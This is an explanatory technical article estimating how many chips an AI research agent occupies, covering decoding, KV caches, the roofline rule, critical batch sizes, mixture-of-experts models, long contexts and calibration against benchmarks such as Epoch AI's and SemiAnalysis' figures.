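# Batch size, latency and serial speed in serving AI research agents

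## What has to be estimated, and how a model produces an agent's thoughts

An AI research agent is a large language model working in a loop. The model writes out its reasoning, calls a tool such as a code interpreter, receives the result as more text, and continues. It runs on specialised chips in a data centre, where one group of chips usually serves many agents at once. We need to estimate how many chips one agent occupies, and how that number changes if the agent has to think faster than a person. This determines how many agents a developer can run on the chips it owns, and the smallest cluster that could run a research team of them.

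Speed mattered less when people read a model's output as it appeared. Language models process and produce text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a cost model from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, puts the old standard for "fast enough" at 10 tokens per second, roughly the pace of a human reader. That standard is obsolete for agents because an agent may produce thousands of tokens of reasoning that nobody reads, and each later step of its work can't start until the earlier ones finish.

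### One token at a time

A language model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers set during training. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 1 trillion of them. At half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). To produce a token, the model turns the text so far into lists of numbers and sends these through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers with its own weights and passes the result to the next. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one. Each weight used contributes one multiplication and one addition per token. Kimi K2.6 uses only about 32 billion of its weights for any one token, so each token requires about 64 billion operations, plus those needed to draw on earlier text.

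The chosen token then joins the text and becomes input to the next pass. This is why an agent cannot think its hundredth token before its ninety-ninth. Pope, Douglas and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, trace much of the difficulty of serving large models quickly to this dependence. In training, the whole text already exists and the chips can work on all its positions together; in generation they have to wait. Extra chips can shorten a pass, but they cannot run the next pass alongside it. A line of reasoning 10,000 tokens long takes 10,000 passes, and at 20 milliseconds a pass that comes to 200 seconds however many chips stand idle elsewhere in the building. (Techniques that guess several tokens ahead loosen the rule somewhat.)

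The model processes its input tokens in parallel because they are all available at the start. Engineers call this phase prefill. The model then writes its output one token at a time in a phase called decoding, and each pass in this phase is a decoding step.

Pope and colleagues ran PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, on 64 of Google's own chips. The system took in 64 new tokens from a user, drew on 1,920 tokens of earlier conversation that it had already processed, and wrote a 64-token reply in 1.9 seconds. At 29 milliseconds per generated token, their figure for small loads, writing the reply accounts for nearly all of that time, so processing the 64 new input tokens took almost none.

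Consulting the earlier conversation took little computation because the system had kept a record of it. Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the newest token draw on earlier ones, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a "key" and a "value". These do not change once computed, so the serving software stores them in the KV cache. Each decoding step then computes only the newest token instead of processing the entire text again, but the chips must still fetch the stored keys and values. *BridgeKV* (2026), a paper on dividing prefill and decoding between two models, explains that prefill runs once per request, while each decoding step rereads both the weights and the growing cache. This rereading usually limits decoding speed more than the arithmetic does.

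All agents running on the same copy of a model share its weights, but each agent has its own KV cache. For Kimi K2.6 with about 8,500 tokens of context, Epoch AI estimates the cache at about 265 megabytes per request, which is tiny compared with the 500 gigabytes of weights. But total cache memory grows with the number of agents, and agents' contexts are much longer than 8,500 tokens.

The length of the input depends on whose agents are measured. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark from recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*. *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, reports a mean input of only about 27,000 tokens for a rival benchmark. The gap is partly because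 SemiAnalysis kept only sessions of at least 20 requests, while Artificial Analysis cuts its sessions to fit the context limits of the models under test.

In both cases most of the input is old text. Each tool result extends the context, but the system reads the earlier text from the cache and only the new part needs prefill. The 444 output tokens are few compared with the 142,016 input tokens, but they are the part the model has to produce one token at a time.

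### A chip in three numbers

The estimate uses three numbers to describe a chip. The arithmetic rate is the number of multiplications and additions the chip can perform per second (FLOP/s). Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second it can move from its memory to its arithmetic units. Memory capacity is the number of bytes it can hold. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists NVIDIA's B200 at 9,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth and 180 gigabytes of memory.

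The last two figures refer to high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which sits in stacks beside the processor. It is the most expensive component of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The processor itself also contains memory, called SRAM, which is far faster but holds far less. The H100, an older chip, has 50 megabytes of on-chip cache, according to NVIDIA, and 80 gigabytes of HBM, 1,600 times as much. A large model's weights are therefore normally stored in HBM, and the chip has to move them to the processor for every pass.

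An estimate of how many agents a chip can run has to include its arithmetic rate, its memory and its links to other chips, along with the time chips spend exchanging results. Doubling a chip's FLOP/s does not necessarily double the number of agents it can run. Epoch AI now rates hardware by its capacity for agent workloads, taking memory and the links between chips into account. By that measure, the capacity of the chips sold grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*.

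The exchange is unavoidable for large models because they do not fit on one chip. Kimi K2.6 needs three B200s just to hold its weights, before any agent has a cache. An instance is the group of chips that together hold and run one copy of the weights, and it can have many more chips than the minimum. NVIDIA sells racks of 72 chips joined by fast links. According to Epoch AI, the GB200 version has 13.4 terabytes of HBM with a total bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. An operator can use a whole rack as one instance or divide it among several.

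### Chips per agent

An instance that served a single agent would have to read the model's weights from memory once for every token. Serving software instead runs many agents through the same pass, so each read of the weights produces one new token for every agent. The number of agents that share a decoding step is the batch size. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about the automation of AI research, calculates the number of running copies of a model as the number of instances times the average batch size.

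Two rates describe the instance's performance. Per-agent speed is the number of tokens per second that one agent receives. It is also called serial speed, because it determines how fast a single line of thought advances, and the industry term for it is "interactivity", as SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* explains. If a decoding step takes 20 milliseconds, every agent in the batch gets 50 tokens per second. Throughput per chip is the total number of tokens per second that all the agents receive, divided by the number of chips.

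Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) states that adding agents to a system raises total throughput but slows each agent down, which is the pattern its tests measure.

Both rates lead to the quantity in question. Suppose an instance has C chips and serves a batch of B agents, each at a speed of s tokens per second. The agents share the chips equally, so each occupies C/B chips. Together they receive B × s tokens per second, which makes the throughput per chip, T, equal to B × s / C. Dividing s by T gives C/B again. Therefore:

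chips per agent = chips in the instance / batch size = per-agent speed / throughput per chip

This identity holds for any model and any chip, provided that the batch is full and all the quantities refer to the same moment. The two right-hand forms are useful because they require different information. Someone who knows how a system is set up can divide the number of chips by the batch size. Published benchmarks usually report speed per user and throughput per chip, so someone who has only those can divide the first by the second and should get the same result.

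Published figures need some care before they go into the formula:

- The throughput has to count output tokens only. Artificial Analysis' current method reports input and output together, including input that the system takes from its cache. For a request with 142,016 tokens in and 444 out, that total is about 320 times the output alone.
- An agent here means one stream of tokens. In 44% of the sessions in SemiAnalysis' benchmark, the main agent starts subagents that work in parallel, and the benchmark counts the whole family as one session. Such a session can take several places in a batch.
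- Per-agent speed covers the time in which tokens are flowing. It leaves out the wait for the first token, and also the pauses while tools run, which have a median of about one second in Artificial Analysis' data. An agent's pace over a working day is lower.
- Some operators run prefill on chips of its own, an arrangement that *BridgeKV* traces to serving systems such as Splitwise and DistServe. If C counts only the decoding chips, the prefill chips come on top.

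### What extra speed costs

In the second form of the identity, doubling the speed doubles the chips per agent if throughput per chip stays the same. That assumption overstates how many more chips are needed, as the following comparison of three ways to run an 8-chip instance shows, using invented round numbers.

| | Ordinary speed | Double speed, throughput unchanged | Double speed, throughput halved |
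|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Tokens per second per agent | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Tokens per second per chip | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Chips per agent | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Time to produce 180,000 tokens | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Chip-minutes for those tokens | 15 | 15 | 30 |

In the middle column, each agent occupies twice as many chips as at ordinary speed, but for half as long, so the job of 180,000 tokens uses 15 chip-minutes either way. The operator has half as many agents, and so half as many separate lines of thought, but each agent does twice the work in the same time and the instance still produces 1,600 tokens per second.

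In the last column, the agents are no faster than in the middle column, but each takes up a whole chip, and the same job uses 30 chip-minutes. The instance's throughput has fallen from 1,600 tokens per second to 800. Each agent now needs four times as many chips as at the starting point. A factor of two comes from doubling the agent's speed, which also doubles its output, and another comes from halving the instance's throughput, which adds no output.

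The same split works for any change of speed. Chips per agent rise by the speedup factor multiplied by the factor by which throughput per chip falls. The speedup factor is the proportional increase, which agents would need even if throughput per chip stayed the same. The throughput factor is the true premium, the extra chip time each token takes because the agents run fast.

Which of the two applies depends on what a project holds fixed. A laboratory that wants a set number of agents, say one for each of a hundred research projects, needs chips for the whole increase. One that has a set amount of thinking to get through has to cover only the premium, since faster agents finish sooner and free their chips for other work. Whether one fast agent is as useful as two slow ones depends instead on how far the research divides into parts that can be done in parallel.

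In the invented example, the throughput in each column was an assumption. For a real model, it has to be estimated from the hardware, starting with the time a single decoding step takes, which is made up of arithmetic, memory traffic, transfers between chips and fixed delays. One can then choose a batch size that fits in memory, spread the model over enough chips to reach the wanted speed, and allow for guessed tokens and faster memory. Dividing the resulting tokens per second by the rate at which a human researcher thinks or writes gives a multiple of human speed, and the identity gives the chips per agent at each multiple.

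## Timing one decoding step: why memory, not arithmetic, sets the pace

In each decoding step, a chip moves the model's weights from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the processor and multiplies numbers by them. It can do both at once, fetching the next weights while it works on the ones it already has. The step therefore takes about as long as the slower of the two jobs. When a large model serves a single agent, moving the weights takes hundreds of times longer than the arithmetic.

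### The roofline rule

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned this comparison into a rule for any program on any processor. They start from the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves from main memory. Their name for this ratio is operational intensity, but AI engineers usually say arithmetic intensity. The rule is:

attainable operations per second = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

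An AMD Opteron processor, for example, could perform 17.6 billion operations per second and move 15 billion bytes per second. Memory limits a program that performs half an operation per byte to 7.5 billion operations per second, less than half the processor's peak. Above roughly one operation per byte, arithmetic becomes the limit. On a graph of speed against operations per byte, the limit rises in a straight line and then runs flat, like the outline of a roof.

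The corner of the roof lies where intensity equals the arithmetic rate divided by the bandwidth. Engineers call this ratio the "machine balance", and the term still appears in ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), slides from a supercomputing course at Argonne National Laboratory. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations and move 3.3 trillion bytes per second, so keeping its arithmetic units busy takes about 600 operations per byte, while decoding for one agent involves only two.

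The rule gives an upper limit on speed, and a badly written program can run far below it.

### One use per read

At 8 bits, each weight occupies one byte and takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Serving a single agent therefore requires two operations for each byte the chip moves, which uses about a three-hundredth of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

The chip can't keep a weight in its cache and reuse it for the agent's next token, because the whole model has to pass through the processor before that token can start. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits takes up 70 gigabytes, 1,400 times the H100's on-chip cache, so by then the weights of later layers have replaced those of the first layers.

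But other agents' tokens are available at the same time. With 30 agents in the batch and 8-bit weights, the chip multiplies each weight by 30 numbers before discarding it, which makes 60 operations per byte. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the general result. Multiplying a batch of B tokens, each represented by D numbers, by a D × F table of weights takes 2BDF operations. At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, the chip moves 2BD bytes of inputs, 2DF bytes of weights and 2BF bytes of outputs. D and F are usually above 8,000 and B is much smaller, so the weights make up nearly all the traffic and the ratio is about B operations per byte. At 8 bits, it is about 2B.

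B is the number of tokens, whether they come from one agent or many. This is why prefill behaves so differently from decoding. When a single agent's prompt has several thousand tokens, the chip uses each weight it reads several thousand times, so arithmetic limits the speed of prefill.

### The critical batch size

The rule is simplest for a dense model, which uses all of its weights for every token. Epoch AI gives the time for one decoding step on one chip as:

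step time = the larger of (bytes per weight × number of weights / bandwidth) and (2 × number of weights × batch size / arithmetic rate)

The first term is the time to read the weights. It does not contain the batch size, because one read serves every agent. The second is the arithmetic, which grows in proportion to the number of agents. The critical batch size is the batch at which the two are equal. Setting one equal to the other, the number of weights cancels out:

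critical batch size = bytes per weight × arithmetic rate / (2 × bandwidth)

A dense model with 8 billion weights therefore has the same critical batch size as one with 70 billion on the same chip. Splitting the model over more chips doesn't change the critical batch size either, because each chip adds compute and memory bandwidth in the same proportion (How To Scale Your Model).

The dense model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits, takes up 70 gigabytes. One H100 reads memory at 3.3 terabytes per second, so reading the weights takes 21.2 milliseconds. Each agent adds 140 billion operations, which take 0.07 milliseconds, so the critical batch size is 21.2 / 0.07, or 303.

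| Batch size | 1 | 30 | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to read the weights (ms) | 21.2 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Time for the arithmetic (ms) | 0.07 | 2.1 | 21.0 | 42.0 |
| Step time (ms) | 21.2 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 42.0 |
| Tokens per second per agent | 47 | 47 | 47 | 24 |
| Tokens per second in total | 47 | 1,400 | 14,100 | 14,300 |
| Chips per agent | 1 | 0.033 | 0.0033 | 0.0017 |

Going from one agent to 300 multiplies the chip's output by 300 without slowing any agent. Cutting the batch from 300 to 30 would therefore require ten times as many chips per agent and would not make the agents faster. Beyond the critical batch size, doubling the batch from 300 to 600 halves each agent's speed and adds almost no output. In that case, Epoch AI advises dividing the agents among several instances. Two chips serving 300 agents each give every agent 47 tokens per second and use the same chip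 time per token as one chip serving all 600.

In this idealised case, the batch size that gives the cheapest tokens also gives the fastest agents. In practice, operators usually find that larger batches slow each agent down, and Artificial Analysis has measured this slowdown. Much of it comes from reading the KV caches, which agents do not share and the formula leaves out. Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026), in *SLIM*, profiled H100s under load and found that these reads use up the memory bandwidth, while the multiplications by weights continue to benefit from larger batches. When an instance has several chips, the amount of data they exchange also grows with the batch.

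The formula is also optimistic in assuming that the chip overlaps reading and arithmetic perfectly. How To Scale Your Model notes that with no overlap the two times add up, so a step can take up to twice the estimate. The possible error is small at a batch of 30, where the sum is 23 milliseconds instead of 21, and largest near the critical batch size, where the sum is 42. On a real chip, agents therefore begin to slow down somewhat before the batch reaches the critical size.

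The formula also assumes that the hardware reaches the manufacturer's stated rates. Epoch AI assumes that an H100 sustains about 75% of its stated bandwidth and 70% of its stated arithmetic rate. At those rates, a step takes 28 milliseconds and each agent gets 35 tokens per second. The critical batch size changes little, to 283, because both rates fall by similar proportions, but total output at that batch size falls to 10,000 tokens per second. These figures are better for planning than the ones in the table.

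A single H100 could not run the table's larger batches, because the weights fill 70 of its 80 gigabytes. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) calculates that Llama 3 70B, a dense model of this size, needs 1.3 gigabytes of 16-bit cache for a context of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of 128,000. The remaining 10 gigabytes can hold seven of the short contexts but none of the long ones. A batch of 300 short contexts would need about 390 gigabytes. With seven agents, the chip produces at most 330 tokens per second, about 2% of what its arithmetic speed would allow.

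### The same calculation on other chips

The critical batch size depends on a chip's machine balance and the number of bytes per weight. A chip's arithmetic rate varies with the number format, so each row in the table below pairs a chip with a format. The figures for Google's TPU chips and the 16-bit H100 come from How To Scale Your Model, and those for the 64-gigabyte H100 come from Recasens and colleagues.

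| Chip and number format | Arithmetic (trillion operations/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Operations per byte | Critical batch size, dense model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e, 16-bit | 197 | 0.82 | 240 | 240 |
| TPU v6e, 16-bit | 910 | 1.6 | 570 | 570 |
| H100 (80 GB), 16-bit | 989 | 3.35 | 295 | 295 |
| H100 (64 GB), 16-bit | 989 | 1.62 | 610 | 610 |
| H100 (80 GB), 8-bit | 2,000 | 3.3 | 606 | 303 |
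| B200, 4-bit | 9,000 | 8 | 1,125 | 281 |

At 4 bits, the B200 can do almost twice as many operations per byte read as the H100 can at 8 bits. But each byte now holds two weights instead of one, so it also requires twice as many operations. The critical batch size is therefore slightly smaller than the H100's. The 70-billion-weight model takes up 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, which the B200 reads in 4.4 milliseconds, while the H100 takes 21.2 milliseconds to read the 8-bit version.

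From Google's TPU v5e to the v6e, the arithmetic rate rose 4.6-fold while the memory bandwidth only doubled, so an operator needs more than twice the batch to keep the newer chip busy. A single agent runs only twice as fast on the v6e. Williams and colleagues had described the same shift in the successor to their Opteron, which had four times the arithmetic rate with the same memory. According to Patel and Singh, the major manufacturers now release new accelerators about once a year. A single agent's speed depends far more on each new chip's bandwidth than on its advertised arithmetic rate.

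The two versions of the H100 in the table have the same 16-bit arithmetic speed, but the 64-gigabyte version has half the memory bandwidth. An agent on it would run at half the speed, and the operator would need twice the batch size to reach full output.

The weights can also be stored in a different format from the one used for arithmetic. If an H100 stored the example model at 4 bits but calculated at its 8-bit rate, reading the weights would take 10.6 milliseconds. Each agent would receive 94 tokens per second, and the critical batch size would fall to about 150. Total output at that batch size would still be about 14,000 tokens per second, because the arithmetic is the same. The agents would be twice as fast with no extra chip time per token, if the model works as well with 4-bit weights.

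### Models that read only some of their weights

Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its 1 trillion weights sit in separate blocks called experts, and a small router in each layer picks a few experts for each token, so any one token uses only 32 billion weights. The chips need to read an expert's weights only if at least one agent in the batch uses that expert.

Epoch AI estimates how much a batch reads by means of a sparsity factor s, the number of experts divided by the number that each token uses. If tokens choose their experts at random and independently, the chance that one token leaves a given expert unused is 1 − 1/s. The chance that all b tokens in a batch leave it unused is that number multiplied by itself b times. The rest is the share that the chips have to read:

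share of expert weights read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

For a model that uses 8 of 256 experts per token, s is 32. The share then grows as follows:

| Batch size | 1 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of expert weights read | 3% | 27% | 61% | 96% | almost 100% |

Here batching slows agents down from the second agent on. A batch of 30 makes the chips read about 20 times as many expert weights as a single agent does. If these reads determine the step time, 30 agents together produce only about 1.5 times as many tokens per second as one agent, and each runs at a twentieth of the speed. Between 100 and 300 agents, the reads grow by only 4%, so total output nearly triples and each agent loses very little speed. An operator of such a model therefore has good reasons to run either a very small batch or one well above s, but little reason to run one in between.

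For Kimi K2.6 at half a byte per weight, generating a token for a single agent requires reading 16 gigabytes of weights, compared with 500 gigabytes for a batch that uses every expert. The single agent's speedup is smaller than this difference suggests, because reading weights takes only part of each step's time, and other delays account for more of it as the reads get shorter.

The critical batch size is also much larger than for a dense model. Once the batch uses every expert, the chips must read all the weights, but each token needs arithmetic with only some of them. This multiplies the critical batch size by the ratio of total weights to weights used per token, which is 31 for Kimi K2.6. On B200s, the critical batch size would be about 8,800 agents if the model could run at the chips' full 4-bit rate. At a batch of 300, the chips would use about 3% of their arithmetic capacity, and memory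 would still limit the speed.

The formula gives an upper estimate of how many experts are read, because it treats the choice of experts as random. Routers favour some experts over others, so more tokens go to the same experts and more of the others go unread. Epoch AI adds that the formula would need changing for models such as DeepSeek-V3, which have shared experts that every token uses. The weights outside the experts, including those for attention, must also be read, since every token uses them.

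### How close real chips come to the limit

Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, tested the simplest case, one stream of tokens on one chip. He was interested in robots and vehicles, where a single user waits for each token and there is no batch to share each read of the weights. He ran three dense models with 7 to 8 billion weights at 16 bits on four NVIDIA chips, with contexts from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Four of the 48 combinations ran out of memory. For each of the other 44, he timed 30 steps after five warm-up steps and took the median. He then compared the median with the minimum time given by the roofline rule, which is the size of the weights and the cache divided by the chip's stated bandwidth.

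These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a context of 2,048 tokens:

| Chip | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Shortest possible step (ms) | Measured step (ms) | Share of the limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 0.30 | 51.2 | 63.2 | 81% |
| L40S | 0.86 | 17.8 | 24.6 | 72% |
| A100 | 2.04 | 7.5 | 24.2 | 31% |
| H100 | 3.35 | 4.6 | 17.0 | 27% |

The H100 has 11 times the memory bandwidth of the L4 but was only 3.7 times as fast. The A100 has more than twice the memory bandwidth of the L40S but was barely faster. The other two models showed the same pattern.

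Chen's explanation is that the roofline rule leaves out the time it takes to launch kernels, the small programs that a chip runs to compute the model's output. The server's ordinary processor launches about 280 kernels for each token in this model, and every launch takes time however fast the chip's memory is. On the L4, launches go on in the background while the chip waits for weights. The H100 finishes each kernel so quickly that it has to wait for the next launch. Epoch AI's cost model similarly adds a fixed time for launches to the larger of the reading and arithmetic times.

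To test the explanation, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an NVIDIA feature that records the whole series of launches once and then replays it as a single command, without changing the kernels. He decided beforehand that a speedup below about 1.15 on the H100, or above it on the L4, would count against the explanation. Across ten fresh sessions, the H100's average step fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.26. The L4's speedup was 1.03.

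This is good evidence that launches slow the H100, but they account for less than a third of the gap between its speed and the limit. Steps in the ten sessions averaged about 10 milliseconds longer than the memory reads alone would require, and CUDA Graphs removed 3 of those milliseconds. (These sessions were faster than the run in the table and would put the H100 at 31% of the limit.) Even with the launches bundled, a step took 2.6 times as long as the memory reads alone would require. Chen calls launch overhead the binding constraint on the H100, but his experiment does not support a claim that strong. Part of the remaining gap is probably because the chip does not reach its full rated bandwidth. At the 75% that Epoch AI assumes, the shortest possible step would be about 6 milliseconds instead of 4.6. The experiment does not explain the other 5 or 6 milliseconds.

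The 27% can't be assumed to hold for the large models that research agents use. Chen ran his tests with general-purpose software, and he notes that dedicated serving systems already use CUDA Graphs on chips like the H100. He did not test NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B200. Reading the weights of a 70-billion-weight model takes far longer, so more of the launch time can overlap with the reading. But a model that size also has more layers, about 80 against 28 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and each layer adds its own launches. Each step of a large model also contains some fixed time, which makes up a growing share of the step as memory gets faster.

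Chen's data also allow a small test of whether batching slows each decoding step. With CUDA Graphs on, going from one stream to four on the H100 lengthened the step from 11.8 to 14.8 milliseconds, whereas the roofline rule predicts almost no change at such a short context. Even with the longer step, four streams together produced 3.2 times as many tokens per second as one.

Chen's last set of measurements tests the effect of reducing the bytes per weight. Compressing Qwen-2.5-7B from 16 bits per weight to about 4 should cut the shortest possible step on the L4 from 51 milliseconds to 13. Chen tried three common software packages, which all compressed the model about equally. The measured step took 62 milliseconds before compression, 59 with bitsandbytes, 45 with AutoAWQ and 17 with ExLlamaV2. Chen attributes the poor result of bitsandbytes to its expanding the weights to 16 bits before multiplying,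 and that of AutoAWQ to kernels that its developers had tuned for an older generation of chips. The bytes per weight in the formula are the bytes that the software actually moves, so an estimate that assumes half a byte holds only for software that keeps the weights compressed all the way to the processor.

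## Choosing a batch size when agents carry long contexts

The formula for the critical batch size counts only the weights as memory traffic. With the agents' KV caches included, the memory side of the roofline rule becomes:

step time = (size of weights + batch size × cache per agent) / memory bandwidth

Each agent added to a batch lengthens the step for all the others, because the chips must also read its cache, which grows with the length of its context. Epoch AI works through the case of Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. At the rack's 576 terabytes per second, reading the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds. An agent with about 8,500 tokens of context has a cache of 265 megabytes, or about 31 kilobytes per token, which adds 0.0005 milliseconds. It takes about 1,900 such agents before the caches take as long to read as the weights. With 128,000 tokens of context, each agent's cache is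 4 gigabytes, and it takes only 125 agents to reach that point.

At that batch size, each agent runs at half the speed it would reach if the rack only had to read the weights, and the rack produces half its maximum output. Output has a maximum because a larger batch shares each reading of the weights among more tokens, but every token still requires reading one cache. For agents with 128,000 tokens of context, the maximum is 576 terabytes per second divided by 4 gigabytes per token, or about 144,000 tokens per second. Doubling the batch from 500 to 1,000 raises the rack's output by 11% and slows each agent by 44%.

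Recasens and colleagues saw this levelling-off on H100s. They found that it depends on the total number of tokens across all contexts, which they call the active context, and not on batch size alone. Forty agents with 100,000 tokens each put the same load on memory as 400 agents with 10,000 each. In their tests of small models, throughput levelled off well before the caches filled the chip's memory. An operator could therefore give up as much as 55 gigabytes of memory with little loss of throughput.

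The model's design matters as much as the chip. A 128,000-token context takes up over ten times as much memory in Llama 3 70B as in Kimi K2.6. This is partly because Kimi compresses the keys and values it stores (multi-head latent attention), and partly because Epoch AI assumes one byte per stored number for Kimi, while the Llama figure assumes two. With this compression, attention requires three to four times as much arithmetic during decoding, but the chips have spare computing capacity then.

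### When memory fills up first

The caches also have to fit in memory. Four B200s have 720 gigabytes, and Kimi K2.6's weights leave 220 gigabytes free, enough for 55 agents with 128,000 tokens each. A full GB200 rack has room for about 3,200 such agents.

A B200 needs 22.5 milliseconds to read its entire 180 gigabytes of memory. If the memory is full and every agent is decoding, a step takes at least that long, so no agent gets more than 44 tokens per second. If agents need to run faster than this, reading time should limit the batch size before memory capacity does. Capacity matters mainly because agents spend part of their time waiting for tools or subagents, and their caches take up memory even when nothing reads them.

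Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, replayed recorded coding sessions on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights. The median request had 88,000 tokens of input, and one in a hundred had more than 675,000. The B200s held 22 million tokens of context in HBM for 196 simultaneous sessions, and the B300s held 43 million for 384, or about 112,000 tokens per session on both. The B300 has only 50% more memory than the B200, but the B300s held nearly twice as much context because the weights take up the same amount of memory on either. On eight chips, 4-bit weights would fill about 800 gigabytes, leaving 640 on the B200s and 1,360 on the B300s.

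When the caches outgrow HBM, the server can move some to its ordinary memory and fetch them back when the agent resumes. On the B200s, 73% of the input tokens were cached in HBM and nearly 20% in ordinary memory. Fetching takes time, but less than recomputing. In a test of AMD's serving software, reloading 32,000 tokens took 0.32 seconds, while processing them again took about 2.5. Poor memory management can also stop the server altogether. Quilici and colleagues describe a case in which many requests with over 100,000 tokens each reserved space for their whole context before loading it. Together they used up the memory, so none could proceed, and the server froze after 28 requests. Once the software reserved space piece by piece, the server completed 120.

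Benchmarks of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-weight model, give some idea of how much extra memory helps. At 50 tokens per second per agent, a GB200 rack handles 4,579 tokens per second per chip, input and output combined, on the same agent workload, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72*. A GB300 rack handles 8,047, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*. The two racks have the same memory bandwidth, so the gain has to come from the GB300's larger memory, its faster arithmetic or better software, but these figures don't show how much each contributes.

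### Where throughput stops rising

Epoch AI's model of May 2026 also includes the work of processing the input. It assumes requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and it assumes that the chips use their idle arithmetic units during decoding to process other requests' input. The total time for a batch is then the larger of all the arithmetic and all the memory traffic. For a batch of B requests, the rack needs:

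| | Arithmetic (ms) | Memory traffic (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Processing 8,000 input tokens | 1.0 × B | 0.9 |
| Producing 1,000 output tokens | 0.3 × B or 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

Epoch AI derives 0.3 for the arithmetic of decoding but uses 0.5 when it adds up the total. With 0.5, arithmetic starts to take longer than memory traffic at 869 requests, the figure Epoch AI reports. With 0.3, that point comes at about 1,090 requests. Beyond it, a larger batch slows every request and brings no benefit.

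With longer inputs, the crossover comes at a much smaller batch size, because attention compares each input token with the ones before it, so its arithmetic grows with the square of the input length. Epoch AI puts the crossover at 130 requests for 25,000 input tokens, but doesn't show the steps. Scaling up the entries in the table gives about 200. Part of the gap may arise because attention calculations cannot overlap with the rest in Epoch AI's full model.

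Neither number is a good guide to the batch size for agents. Epoch AI treats each request as a single exchange with entirely new input, so a 25,000-token request brings 25 new input tokens per output token, far more than agents bring. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports that a perfect cache would supply 99.2% of the median request's input in its recorded sessions. That would leave about 1,100 new tokens, or 2.6 for each of the 444 output tokens.

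If processing the input takes no time, Epoch AI's figures leave 0.3 milliseconds of arithmetic per agent and 0.5 milliseconds of cache reading, so arithmetic never catches up as the batch grows. Throughput keeps rising slowly towards the limit set by cache reads, with no crossover to mark where to stop adding agents. The operator therefore chooses the batch size based on how slow an agent may be.

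Reusing caches makes the largest difference for long contexts. Epoch AI estimates that the world's 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks could produce 500 million output tokens per second for requests with 128,000 input tokens, or about 10,000 per rack. Processing that much input from scratch takes a GB200 rack roughly 85 milliseconds per request at full arithmetic capacity. A rack whose agents reuse their caches should therefore produce considerably more output tokens per second.

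### Calibrating the estimate

The estimates so far assume that the chips run at their rated speeds. Epoch AI compared its performance model with 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, from SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark. K2.5 appears to have the same core design as K2.6. Before calibration, the performance model overestimated performance fivefold on average. Epoch AI then fitted three corrections to the data: the chips achieve 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, and each step takes an extra 5 milliseconds whatever the batch size.

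The 30% is far below the 75% that Epoch AI assumed for a single H100. It accounts for the time chips spend exchanging results, which the model does not include separately. The 5 milliseconds cover launch delays, scheduling and uneven use of the experts.

These 5 milliseconds alone limit an agent to 200 steps per second, however small the batch. That means at most 200 tokens per second, unless guessed tokens let a step yield more than one. The memory limit is far higher in an example from SemiAnalysis, where a server with eight B200s could in theory make 3,047 passes per second through the weights that GLM-5, another Chinese model, needs for one token. The fastest result from conventional software with 8,000 input tokens was 181 tokens per second, even with newer chips and guessed tokens.

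For decoding on a whole GB200 rack, the calibrated formula is:

step time in ms = 5 + (weights read + batch size × cache per agent) / (30% of 576 TB/s)

Once the batch is large enough to use every expert, reading the weights takes 2.9 milliseconds. Each agent adds 0.0015 milliseconds at 8,500 tokens of context and 0.023 milliseconds at 128,000. The table below also accounts for the fact that small batches don't read every expert, and it assumes that other chips process new input.

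| Batch size | Tokens/s per agent, 8,500 tokens of context | Tokens/s per rack | Tokens/s per agent, 128,000 tokens of context | Tokens/s per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 196 | 195 | 195 |
| 10 | 179 | 1,800 | 172 | 1,700 |
| 30 | 156 | 4,700 | 142 | 4,200 |
| 100 | 130 | 13,000 | 101 | 10,100 |
| 300 | 120 | 36,000 | 67 | 20,200 |
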